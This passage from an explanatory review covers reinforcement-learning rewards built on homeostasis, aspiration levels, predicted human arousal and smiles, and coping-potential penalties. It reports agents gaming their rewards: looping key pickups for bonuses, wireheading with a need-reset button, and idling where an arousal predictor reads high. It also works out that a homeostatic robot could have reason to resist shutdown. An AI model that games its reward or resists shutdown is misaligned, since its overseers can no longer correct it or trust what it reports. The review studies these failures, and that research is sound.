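total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the total is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives. The agent cannot change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives low, and no plan can yield more than D₀. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves the same equivalence for agents that act in continuous time. A potential-based term would equal Dₜ₋₁ − γDₜ and leave the best policy unchanged, whereas the homeostatic reward lacks that γ and therefore slightly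 penalizes the agent for every step it spends in need.

An agent that does not discount future rewards is not penalised for letting its drive rise temporarily. With γ = 1, its total reward over a life of fixed length depends only on its first and last drives, so it could starve itself almost to death and lose nothing, provided it ate enough in the end. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with an hour's walk in the hills between two fixed points, where a route over the summit scores the same as one along the valley if equal climbs and descents cancel out whenever they happen. They suggest that this is one reason animals discount future rewards.

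### Paying for relief alone

A programmer can easily leave out the penalty for getting worse, for example by setting negative rewards to zero or giving a bonus whenever the agent eats. Suppose a fully charged robot can lose 4 units of charge in one step by running its motors needlessly, then regain them in the next. With γ = 0.9, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan, starting fully charged | Relief rewarded, worsening penalised | Relief rewarded only |
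|---|---|---|
| Stay fully charged | 0 | 0 |
| Drain and recharge once | −0.40 | 3.60 |
| Drain and recharge forever | −2.11 | 18.95 |

Under the full formula, making itself hungry subtracts 4 from the robot's reward and being fed then adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot loses overall. If only relief is rewarded, the robot gains 3.6 in the first round and also gains in every later round, so its best policy is to repeat the cycle of deprivation and relief endlessly.

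Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a closely related reward as a control. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a MiniGrid world. It also earned a fixed bonus for events such as picking up the key, with no penalty for dropping it. In all 20 training runs, the agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, about 297 times in an episode of at most 640 steps.

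Some designers want such a cycle. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2018) describes an agent with two models. The first predicts what will happen from the agent's situation and action, and the second makes the prediction without knowing the action. The agent earns reward when the second model catches up with the first. Familiar actions then stop producing reward, which is the sense in which the agent becomes bored, and it has to try something that the second model cannot yet predict. It receives no penalty for reopening the gap between the models. Yu and colleagues compare this process to a thrower who keeps inventing throws for a catcher who keeps learning them. Their agents built better models of their worlds than other curious agents did, so the cycle produces knowledge, unlike that of the robot that drains its battery and ends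 each round where it began.

Harry Klopf made an argument for preferring open-ended rewards of this kind in 1982. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), he held that theories of homeostasis were too limiting to explain intelligence, because a system that only corrects deviations has nothing to pursue once it has corrected them.

Even with the penalty in place, an extra reward can push an agent past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus T for food that tastes good, regardless of the animal's needs. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each meal supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K. With K = 1 and T = 4, the animal eats as though its target were 2 units higher. Simulated animals that started 50 units short settled above their true set point when the food was tasty, and at the set point when it was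 plain. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a possible explanation for overeating. The result is also relevant to any agent that earns task reward for consuming the resource it is supposed to regulate, because that reward is added in the same way as the taste bonus.

### What a satisfied agent does

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent stops when it has had enough. Thirsty animals in an older experiment pecked a key more and more as they learned that it gave water, then less and less as they drank their fill. The simulated agent did the same. A standard learner with a fixed reward for water would have kept pecking.

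The agent can also act before a need arises. In another experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent also learned to do this, because warming in advance reduced its total deviation from normal temperature over the day.

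How an agent switches between needs depends on the constants n and m in the drive formula. If n = m = 1, a unit of food and a unit of water always bring the same relief. If n = 4 and m = 2, larger needs have a disproportionate effect on the drive. An agent that is 3 units short of food and 2 short of water has a drive of √(81 + 16) = 9.85. One unit of food lowers it to 5.66, a reward of 4.19, while one unit of water lowers it only to 9.06, a reward of 0.79. If the agent were not hungry, the same water would earn 3. The hungrier the agent is, the smaller its reward for meeting any other need. The curvature of the drive function also makes the agent prefer a steady supply to an erratic one of the same total size.

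An agent whose needs keep returning also has a reason to defend its supplies. Every step spent in need lowers its total reward, so the robot gains by keeping its charger within reach, stopping others from blocking it, and protecting its own body. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) stresses that the variables in such agents are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. The defensive behaviour is deduced from the formula, however, since Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals had no stores to guard and no rivals.

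The formula also limits how much reward a robot can gain by defending its supply. In the table above, draining and recharging forever scores 2.11 less than staying fully charged. A robot that would otherwise go through that cycle would therefore give up at most 2.11 in reward for a perfectly secure supply, however large the stockpile. A robot rewarded for each unit it owned would have no such limit. Designers can also give the total reward a set point. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostatic regulation as bringing the agent's total return as close as possible to a target, so earning too much counts against the agent as well as earning too little.

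Whether the agent resists being switched off depends on how the program scores what comes afterwards. If the reward stops, a fully charged robot receives 0 from then on, while staying on through the cycle is worth −2.11, so it would do better switched off. A robot that is 4 units short would do best to recharge first. If the program treats a switched-off robot as jumping to 10 units short and staying there, switching off gives a fully charged robot −10, and it has a strong reason to resist. A designer who models a living body would probably score death this way, since homeostasis exists to prevent it.

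### A button that resets the needs

The reward depends on what the agent senses about its body, and those readings can be wrong. For example, animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin attribute this to animals overestimating how much it will relieve their hunger, and note that their proof fails when such estimates are biased. An artificial agent may also be able to change the readings directly. Researchers call this wireheading: the agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

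Metoyer tested whether the ceiling on homeostatic reward protects against wireheading. The agent needed to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly, and the drive was the sum of their squares. The agent could therefore earn at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per episode from relief, plus up to 1 for completing the task. Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. On 200 sampled layouts, the best plans Metoyer found used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal, earning at least 1.46 in total.

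The trained agents did not find these plans. Across four settings of the key-and-door task, they learned it in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in 0 of 20 with it. One of the four key-and-door settings shows how the reset affected a helpful signal and what happened when Metoyer penalized its use.

| Reward in the key-and-door task | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 |
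|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and relief, no reset | 20 |
| With a free reset | 1 |
| With a reset costing 0.01 a press | 3 |
| With a reset costing 0.1 a press | 20 |
| With a reset costing 1 a press | 20 |

The agents with the free reset behaved almost at random. They kept their needs low and collected over 90 per cent of the available relief, but earned less than half the total reward of the best plans. This is more a failure of learning than reward hacking, because the agents scored poorly even on the reward as written. A likely cause is that easy relief removed the signal that had been leading them to the key and the door.

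Agents also learned the deprivation-and-relief cycle in cases where the formula does not favor it. When the needs grew quickly, agents without a reset button repeatedly dropped and picked up the key in up to 18 of 20 runs. The agents Metoyer examined lost reward by doing this because their other two needs went unmet. In the second task, agents tried it early in training and then stopped. So the identity shows which policy is best, but a standard algorithm may learn a much worse one. Metoyer used one learning algorithm and two small tasks, so it is unknown how often this happens elsewhere.

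The relief signal without the reset also succeeded in large part because the chosen needs included picking up objects and opening doors, which were steps towards the goal. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, the agent learned less well than one with an ordinary novelty bonus.

### Habituation and rising aspirations

A homeostatic agent's set point stays where the designer put it, but people's standards move. A pay rise feels good until it becomes normal, and a good salary disappoints someone who hoped for a better one. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these tendencies could help an agent learn. Their agents use Q-learning with the reward

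f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward. The habituation term, r − Q, compares r with Q, the agent's current estimate for the action it took. The comparison term, r − ρ, compares r with an aspiration level ρ. The designer sets ρ in these simulations, and no agent can see how another is doing, whereas people may pick up their aspirations from their peers.

Dubey and colleagues chose the weights by how well agents performed with them, as Singh's group had done for the bird, and scored every agent on task reward alone. The agents looked for food on a 7 × 7 grid with walls and a few harmful squares.

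| World | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands somewhere random after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps by penalizing empty squares. With ρ = 0.9, the agent receives −0.9 for an empty square, so its estimates for squares it has tried soon fall below those for untried squares, which are still 0. The agent therefore keeps moving until it finds food.

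Like the constant in the predator's reward, a fixed aspiration level ρ cannot change which policy is best in a task that never ends. It works like optimistic initialisation, a standard method in which all the estimates start out too high. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.9 at every step has the same effect on the updates as starting every estimate at 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Dubey and colleagues compared the two methods and concluded that subtracting an aspiration level does not reduce to optimistic initialisation. However, the two are algebraically equivalent when the level is fixed and the starting value matches it. They differ when the level changes or the agent also habituates.

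Habituation changes the best policy. Once the value estimates stop changing, the term −w₂Q effectively replaces the discount factor γ with γ/(1 + w₂). For w₂ = 0.9, the best weight for the habituation-only agent when the food moved, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.52, which makes the agent short-sighted. It values a square with permanent food at about 1, where an ordinary agent values it at 100, so it gives up on the square much sooner when the food has gone. This could also make it take a small reward nearby over a larger one farther off.

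The agent's tendency never to be satisfied was clearest in a simpler test, where it repeatedly chose among ten options whose average task rewards drifted over time. The most successful agent raised its aspiration level slightly at every step. It earned 34,609 in task reward, against 32,220 for an agent that made no comparisons and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration level, although scores varied widely between runs. Its own reward, f, kept falling because its aspirations rose faster than its task rewards. Dubey and colleagues treat f as a crude stand-in for momentary happiness, so by that measure the agent became steadily less happy.

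Dissatisfaction did not always help. When the ten options were nearly equal, comparison lowered f and brought no extra task reward. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, some agents began to put off eating by taking long detours around the food, because each meal sent them back to a starting area that they had come to rate very badly.

An agent whose aspirations exceed anything it can get receives a negative reward at every step. Dubey's agents could not end their own runs, but an agent with that ability would do best to stop as soon as possible.

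### Adjustable needs and emotional learning settings

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a neglected need becomes more urgent as it grows. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, starts from theories of human needs such as Maslow's hierarchy, and lets the agent decide how urgent each need is. The reward is

r = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + …

where each u is what an action provides for one need and each n is the weight of that need. The agent learns to choose both its actions and its weights so as to earn the most reward. Yang tested it in scenarios from VIZDoom, a research platform built on the video game *Doom*, and reports better performance than standard algorithms.

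An agent that sets its own weights can increase its reward by ignoring a need that is hard to meet, which a homeostatic agent cannot do. If an action provides 0.9 for health and 0.2 for ammunition, and the weights must add up to 1, the agent gets the most reward by giving health all the weight and ammunition none. This follows from the formula, and a designer could prevent it by fixing the weights or tying them to how deprived the agent is.

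Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, also uses the language of homeostasis, but its emotions adjust the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Stress is a running average of recent disappointments and can raise the learning rate up to sixfold. Curiosity sets how randomly the agent acts, and confidence limits how far its policy can change in one update. The agent gets no reward for being calm or curious, so it has no direct incentive to manipulate these signals.

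In Tiwari's main test, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart, and after 500 episodes the program roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass. The agent with stress recovered within about 50 episodes, while the standard agent never did. The comparison favors the agent with stress, because the standard agent's learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then. An agent with a constant learning rate would have been a fairer baseline. The results come from three small tasks with five runs each.

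### Language models and set points

Tiwari also suggests that a language model could look up facts when its confidence is low, or vary its wording when it starts to repeat itself, but none of Tiwari's experiments involved a language model.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models without training them on a homeostatic reward. They described a simple situation to the model and asked it to manage one or more quantities over many steps. In some tasks each quantity had a target, and too much was as bad as too little. The models often managed this well at first. In some runs they then began to keep increasing a single quantity, ignoring its target and the other quantities, and usually did not recover. In other runs they kept to the targets until the end.

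The models had evidently understood the targets, so a short test would have missed the problem. The experiment cannot show where the tendency comes from, and the tendency may be weaker or absent in models released since. The result still matters to designers of language-model agents, who can put a set point in the reward, where it penalizes excess throughout training, or in the prompt, where it works only as long as the model keeps following it.

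## Agents rewarded by predicted human arousal and smiles

Designers wrote almost all the reward terms described so far by hand. They can instead record people's emotional reactions during a task, train a program to predict those reactions, and reward the agent according to the prediction. They then do not have to specify what makes a situation frightening or enjoyable, but they still have to decide whether the agent should seek the reaction, avoid it or hold it at some level.

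### A car rewarded for a calm pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used the human fight-or-flight response to teach a simulated car to drive through a maze of walls and ramps. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in their fingertips. This response can start before anything has gone wrong.

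Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes in the maze with a pulse sensor on one finger. In one recording, the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. The researchers scaled pulse strength from 0 (stress) to 1 (calm) and trained a neural network to predict it from the car's camera images. The network gave low outputs for views close to a wall or in a tight turn.

The car's reward was

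r = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The car ignores the pulse when λ = 1 and the task when λ = 0. The formula penalises arousal, because a strong pulse means low arousal. McDuff and Kapoor tried it on three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the starting point, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the episode and gave a task reward of −10. The car learned with a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network makes the estimates.

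On all three tasks, cars with a suitable mix of the two rewards learned to earn task reward sooner than cars with only one of them. The best mix varied, but λ = 0.25 was a good choice. McDuff and Kapoor attribute the faster learning mainly to the predicted pulse giving feedback at every step, long before the car crashes or arrives. Episodes ended in collisions, so they measured safety by episode length. Cars with the pulse reward lasted longer than cars without it.

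At low values of λ the car stayed safe by hardly moving. As an invented example, suppose that driving earns a task reward of 1 a step with a predicted pulse of 0.7, and that standing in an open space earns no task reward with a predicted pulse of 0.9. With λ = 0.25, driving is worth 0.25 + 0.525 = 0.775 a step and standing still 0.675. With λ = 0.1, driving is worth 0.73 and standing still 0.81, so the best policy is to park. If standing still is the calmer option, any formula of this kind has a value of λ below which it earns more than driving.

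McDuff and Kapoor tested whether their network did more than detect walls by training another car with the predicted pulse replaced by 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance to the wall. On the speed task, the car with the pulse reward earned more reward and lasted longer. They believe the network also picks up context, such as the danger of turning at high speed. This explanation is a conjecture, and one hand-written formula tested on one task is a weak baseline.

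The experiments did not compare the pulse reward with a constant one. A network that output 0.5 for every image would, with λ = 0.25, add 0.375 to the reward at each step. That would encourage the car to avoid collisions, because a crash ends the rewards, even though the network would contain no information about danger. The wall formula also rewards the car for surviving, so the comparison with it is a partial check. It is unclear how much of the car's caution came from the drivers' pulses and how much from being rewarded for staying on the road.

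### Smiles as a guide to exploration

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, based the reward on enjoyment instead of stress. Five people, told only to explore, drove around a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each. Software measured their smiles from webcam video, and the researchers trained a network to predict the probability of a smile from a single image of the driver's view. They treated smiles as a rough sign of positive valence but acknowledged that people smile for many reasons.

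Although they call the prediction a reward, the car did not learn from it. The researchers first trained a driving policy to imitate a human driver. For each of five steering angles a, this policy gives a probability f(a). They then added the predicted smile h(a) for the view in that direction, and the car took the angle with the highest value of

f(a) + 6 × h(a)

Since f(a) lies between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.17 in predicted smile probability is enough to override the imitation policy, even when that policy puts all its weight on one action. But the car looks only one step ahead, so it does not plan a route to places where people would smile, as an agent trained by reinforcement learning might. Zadok and colleagues chose this method because reinforcement learning would have needed far more driving.

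Each car drove at 2.5 metres per second for a total of 2,000 seconds, starting from a random point and restarting from a new one after each collision. One of the rival cars used the predicted pulse instead of the smile.

| Policy | Average time to collision (seconds) | Area covered per episode (m²) | Area covered per second (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 | 230 |
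| Imitation only | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smile | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |

Compared with imitation alone, the smile term raised the area covered in an episode by 46 per cent and reduced collisions by 29 per cent. But episodes were also 51 per cent longer and the car covered slightly less ground per second, so the gain in area came from crashing less often rather than from exploring more efficiently. Coverage per second had little room to improve, because the researchers counted everything within 3 metres of the car as covered, and a car at this speed can sweep at most about 15 square metres a second.

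The smile reward compares more favourably with the pulse reward. The pulse-guided car lasted longest but covered only 10.9 square metres a second, which suggests it went over the same ground more often. The smile-guided car was slightly less safe but covered more of the maze.

Zadok and colleagues also used the images from each car to train a separate vision system to label the parts of a scene. The system needed about half as many episodes from the smile-guided car as from the imitation-only car to reach the same accuracy. The smile-guided car's episodes were about one and a half times as long, however, so the system needed roughly three-quarters as much driving time.

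### Racing games and annotated arousal

A group at the University of Malta used recorded sessions of several video games, each played by more than 100 people who marked how their own arousal rose and fell during the session. To estimate an agent's arousal at a given moment, the program finds recorded moments with similar features, such as speed and score, and uses the arousal that players reported there. In the racing game described below, it averages the five nearest matches and gives closer ones more weight.

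Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect*, combined this with the game score. Their reward was

r = w × arousal match + (1 − w) × score

The arousal match is high when the agent's estimated arousal is close to the average that players reported at the same time in the game. The weight w works in the opposite direction to McDuff and Kapoor's λ, so w = 1 means only arousal counts. The agent used a search method called Go-Explore instead of Q-learning. Go-Explore stores the game states it has reached, returns to one of them, tries random actions from there, and keeps the better route whenever it reaches a stored state again.

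In a simple obstacle-dodging game, agents with w between 0 and 0.75 scored between 69 and 79 per cent of the maximum, about as well as people, who averaged 70 per cent. With w = 1 the score fell to 25 per cent. The arousal match changed far less, from 0.72 with w = 0 to 0.79 with w = 1. An agent that pressed buttons at random scored only 3 per cent but had an arousal match of 0.75, so an agent can evidently do well on this measure without playing like a person. The human players' match was 0.77, lower than that of the agent trained to imitate them, which is possible because no individual player follows the average exactly.

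In *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (2022), Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues moved to a rally-driving game, Solid Rally, and sorted its 108 players into four groups by how they drove. The behaviour reward now also measured imitation, so an agent did well if its score rose at the same pace as its group's average score. The table gives final scores out of 16.

| Players imitated | The players themselves | Pace only (w = 0) | Equal mix (w = 0.5) | Arousal only (w = 1) |
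|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 14.0 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Intermediate | 16.0 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| Advanced | 16.0 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| Expert | 16.0 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 11.0 |

An equal mix made little difference to the score. For agents imitating experts, average speed fell from 42 to 39 as w rose from 0 to 0.5, and to 33 with arousal only. The experts averaged 48.

The last row is surprising because the agent completed most of the race without any reward for driving well. Barthet and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts finish sooner, so the search had to find shorter, more efficient routes and was less likely to get stuck on the first lap. If so, the agent's competence came partly from the length of the experts' races and not only from their arousal. Each experiment had only three runs, and the arousal-only scores varied widely.

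### Penalised, rewarded or matched

Arousal can be pleasant or unpleasant, so the word does not tell a designer which sign to give it. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *Play with Emotion*, compared two choices in the rally game, using the same recordings from 27 expert players. One agent maximised its estimated arousal. Another earned, at each moment,

(1 − |h − t|)²

where h is its estimated arousal and t is the experts' average at that point in the race. A third agent maximised its score and ignored arousal.

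| What the agent maximised | Final score | Mean arousal | Agreement with the experts' arousal over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.3 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Arousal | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Match to experts' arousal | 11.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Agreement in the last column is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for none. The arousal maximiser did not finish its first lap in the run the researchers illustrate. It swerved even when on a good line and spent about 60 per cent of its time off the road. Players' reported arousal tended to be higher off the road and in mid-air. Barthet and colleagues think that players found their own mistakes arousing, perhaps because the mistakes were frustrating, and that the agent therefore reproduced them. The agent that matched the experts mostly stayed on the road, took corners well, and reached high arousal only on a gravity-defying loop.

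Across these experiments and McDuff and Kapoor's car experiment, penalising arousal produced caution, rewarding it produced something like thrill-seeking, and matching it produced imitation. Only the last two results come from the same game and recordings. The pulse signal used for the car also measures fear more than excitement, so the contrast with the car may come partly from the signal and not just from whether arousal was penalised or rewarded.

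Matching prevents escalation because it gives arousal a target level, which changes during the race. When the target is 0.5, an agent at 0.7 loses as much reward as one at 0.3. What the agent learns depends heavily on whose arousal it has to match. If beginners' arousal peaks when they skid off the road, an agent can match them by skidding off at the same moments. The formula treats excitement from a good jump and from a crash the same, since both are high arousal.

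An arousal target can also guide an agent that makes games instead of playing them. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024), a designer must draw a curve showing how arousal should rise and fall during a race, and an agent generates a racetrack meant to produce that pattern in a particular type of player.

### When the prediction is wrong

An agent of this kind earns reward for the predictor's output, which can differ from what a person would actually feel even when the predictor is fairly accurate. McDuff and Kapoor mostly used a network trained on one driver, with a typical error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they report similar results with networks trained on other drivers. Suppose 100 views would all give that driver a pulse of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest of the 100 outputs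 would then be about 0.98 on average. An agent that looks for high outputs will tend to choose that view, although the driver would be no calmer there than at the others. Random errors largely cancel out when a researcher averages over many images, but an agent that searches for the highest output tends to pick views with large positive errors.

The predictor's errors are likely to be worse in situations unlike its training data, which came from people driving these mazes and racetracks in the usual ways. An agent may wedge itself into a corner, face a blank wall for minutes or drive backwards, and the predictor has few or no examples of how people react to that.

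The nearest-match method always gives an estimate, even when no recorded moment resembles the agent's situation. For example, with two recorded moments instead of five, one might have an arousal of 0.9 at distance 1 from the agent's situation and the other an arousal of 0.3 at distance 2. If weights are inversely proportional to distance, the first counts twice as much as the second, and the estimate is 0.7. Distances of 100 and 200 would give the same weights and the same estimate, although neither moment would then resemble what the agent is doing.

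Barthet and colleagues tried a reward for the rally game that falls when the nearest matches disagree with one another:

(1 − |h − t|)² / (1 + σ)

Here σ measures the disagreement. The agent ended up in situations where the matches agreed more, but its score fell from 11.0 to 9.3. The correction also fails in the example above if the distant moments happen to agree. They warn that a game with random events would often produce situations with no clear match. Their rally game was deterministic, which reduced this part of the problem.

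The group's later work gives the clearest sign that an agent can exploit such a predictor. In *Affectively Framework*, Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on three games: a platform game, a shooter and the rally game. Every three seconds, the program used similar recorded moments to estimate whether a player's arousal would be rising. The estimate was 1 if all the matching moments showed a rise and 0 if they all showed a fall. People averaged about 0.5, as expected when arousal rises and then falls again.

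Agents rewarded only for this estimate scored zero points in all 30 test runs of all three games. They found an area near the start where the estimate was high and stayed there. In the platform game, their average estimate was 0.86, so the program kept predicting a rise in arousal during two minutes when almost nothing happened and a person would presumably have been bored. This is probably because players' arousal climbs steeply in the opening seconds, and an agent that never leaves the opening area keeps resembling a player who has just begun.

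Giving arousal and behaviour equal weight did not reliably help. In the platform game, the agent explored at first, then settled in the starting area and finished with no points and an average arousal estimate of 0.83. In the rally game, the agent with the mixed reward scored 65 per cent of the maximum, compared with 41 per cent for the agent rewarded for behaviour alone. Its average arousal estimate was the lowest of all the agents tested, so success at raising arousal cannot explain its better driving. The difference may be due to chance, because only one agent was trained for each reward in each game. Barthet and colleagues called for longer training and other algorithms, but the project page for the *Affectively Framework* lists no later paper.

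None of these teams tested the problem directly by showing people the situations that their agents had reached and measuring their reactions. McDuff and Kapoor checked their network against the last quarter of the human driving recordings. They showed that it can predict a driver's pulse from views that people reach, but did not test it on those the car reaches. Zadok and colleagues report how well their software recognises a smile on a face, but not how accurately their network predicts one from the view of the maze. The Malta group had no recordings of people's reactions to its agents' play and judged the results partly by intuition.

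Zadok's smile-guided car had little opportunity to exploit prediction errors because it only chose among five directions at each step. An agent trained to maximise predicted smiles over a whole drive would have far more. The network predicts smiles from a single image, so the agent could keep circling a spot that made drivers smile and earn the full reward each time, even though people stop smiling at things they have seen many times. This is a deduction from the design, since nobody trained such an agent.

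### Faster learning and different goals

A predicted emotion can help an agent learn a task sooner, or it can change what the agent is trying to do. McDuff and Kapoor's main experiments mix the two effects. With a constant λ, the predicted pulse stays in the reward, so the policy that maximises the reward may not be the best one for the task alone.

They also tried a version in which the pulse reward fades, with

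λ = 1 − 1/N

where N is the number of the episode. In the first episode, the car earns reward only for the predicted pulse. By the second the task has half the weight, by the tenth 90 per cent, and by the ninety-fifth almost 99 per cent. On the speed task, this car lasted longer between collisions than the car with the best constant mix. It learned not to crash before it had much reason to hurry. Because the weight of the pulse shrinks towards zero, the reward ends up almost the same as the task reward, and errors in the predictor matter less and less.

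Barthet and colleagues found another way to keep the goal unchanged. In one set of experiments with the rally game, they used score alone to decide which routes to keep, and used the match to experts' arousal only to choose which stored states to search from. The final score rose from 12.3 to 13.3, and the agent spent less time off the road. The researchers present this as support for the neurologist Antonio Damasio's hypothesis that emotion helps people make decisions. A gain of one point over three runs in one game is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that players' arousal can guide a program's search without becoming part of its goal.

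Neither method would produce a car that stays cautious when the task reward favours speed. That requires the predicted pulse to keep a substantial weight in the reward, which gives the car all of its training to find views that the network wrongly rates as calm.

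## Grid-world agents penalised for low coping potential

McDuff and Kapoor used the pulses of people who had driven near walls to train their car to recognise danger. A designer can also compute an appraisal of danger from the agent's surroundings, without human data. *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed, 2024) does this for coping potential, the appraisal of how well one can deal with a situation. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid by turning left, turning right or stepping forward, and has to reach a moving goal without hitting moving obstacles. Its reward is higher the sooner it reaches the goal, and is −1 if it fails or runs out of time.

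In July 2026 a single researcher published a much larger follow-up using the same appraisals. It is the most direct test so far of what an agent does when its reward depends on coping potential. The agents gave up a valuable goal to stay away from danger, rather than trying to dominate their surroundings.

### A coping score based on sight

Both programs compute six appraisals at every step:

- Motivational relevance and goal congruence both rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. One uses the distance in grid steps and the other the straight-line distance.
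- Certainty and novelty both come from the probabilities that the agent gives to its next action. Both are high when it strongly favours one action and low when it is undecided.
- Anticipation is high when a small network has predicted the latest reward accurately.
- Coping potential is the share of known threats that are outside the agent's view.

The six names refer to only about four different quantities. "Novelty" is also an odd label for a number that is highest when the agent is most certain about what to do, because people are usually less certain in unfamiliar situations.

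The program passes all six numbers to the part of the agent that estimates values. In the follow-up's test of control, only coping potential enters the reward:

C = 1 − (threats in view ÷ known threats)

r = task reward − ε(1 − C)

The constant ε sets the size of the penalty. If the agent knows of four threats and can see one, C is 0.75, and with ε = 0.3 the agent's reward falls by 0.075 at that step. If it can see none, C is 1 and there is no penalty. The penalty never becomes a positive reward, so unlike the predator's reward for familiarity, it can't give the agent a reason to prolong an episode.

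The formula leaves out what the agent can do to a threat. It also leaves out distance, so an obstacle right behind the agent counts as under control and one six squares ahead does not. Because C is the share of threats the agent can't see, adding unseen threats improves its score. Four more would raise C from 0.75 to 0.875, while removing the three existing unseen threats would lower it to 0, even though the agent would be safer.

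### Giving up the better goal

The follow-up covers 1,375 training runs in seven small grid worlds. The researcher tried to produce seven patterns of behaviour named after psychiatric conditions (anxiety, mania, compulsive checking, depression, impulsivity, addiction and post-traumatic stress), each by changing one number in the agent's training. Most conditions had 10 runs with different random seeds, and anxiety had 30. The researcher fixed the measures of each "symptom" in advance. Four other kinds of agent were trained for comparison: a standard one, one with noise added to its value estimates, one with a novelty bonus from random network distillation, and one that received the appraisals but had an unchanged reward.

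The researcher acknowledges that the clinical names are analogies. Nobody has checked these analogies against the behaviour of people or animals. "Anxiety" here means the penalty for low coping potential.

The main test of that penalty uses a 9 × 9 world with two equally distant goals. The more valuable goal lies beyond a corridor lined with lava, which kills the agent. The other is worth 15% as much and has an open path to it.

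| Penalty ε | Share of choices for the risky goal | The same share as a number of agents out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 13 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0 |

At the largest penalty the agents still completed the task, but always at the safe goal. None of the comparison agents reproduced the pattern.

The last column is a reconstruction. The published shares and margins of error match what you would get if each trained agent always made the same choice. If so, a larger penalty made more agents abandon the better goal altogether, rather than making each agent a little more cautious.

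The formula cannot explain the effect of the smallest penalties. If the risky goal is worth 1 and the safe one 0.15, a 20-step walk with every threat in view throughout incurs a total penalty of 0.2 at ε = 0.01, so the risky goal is still better by 0.65. At ε = 0.03 it is better by at least 0.25. Yet the share of agents choosing it fell to 0.43 at ε = 0.01 and 0.20 at ε = 0.03. The cause is probably how the agents learned. An agent has to survive the corridor several times before it learns what the far goal is worth, and a small penalty along the way may be enough to make it settle on the safe goal first. Even without a penalty, about 8 of the 30 agents settled on the safe goal, as did about half of a separate batch of 10 agents trained without the penalty.

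At ε = 0.3, the formula itself can make the safe goal the better choice. Six steps with half the lava in view add a penalty of 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.85 difference between the two goals.

The researcher also tested whether any penalty of this size would have had the same effect, by corrupting the coping signal so that the penalty no longer depended on what the agent faced. In the two-goal world, the avoidance depended on the intact signal, which is good evidence that the agents there were responding to the sight of lava and not just to a harsher reward. The test was uninformative in a narrower lava world, because no agent had room to keep its distance.

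The penalty had no effect in a later test in MiniWorld, a three-dimensional environment where the agent sees raw images. The standard agent already took the safe route every time, so the penalty could not make it more cautious. The result therefore neither supports nor undermines the grid-world findings.

These agents also had no response to threats except retreat. They could turn and step forward, but they couldn't remove lava, bridge it or push an obstacle aside. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a sense of control can produce avoidance, but not that an agent able to destroy threats would choose to avoid them instead.

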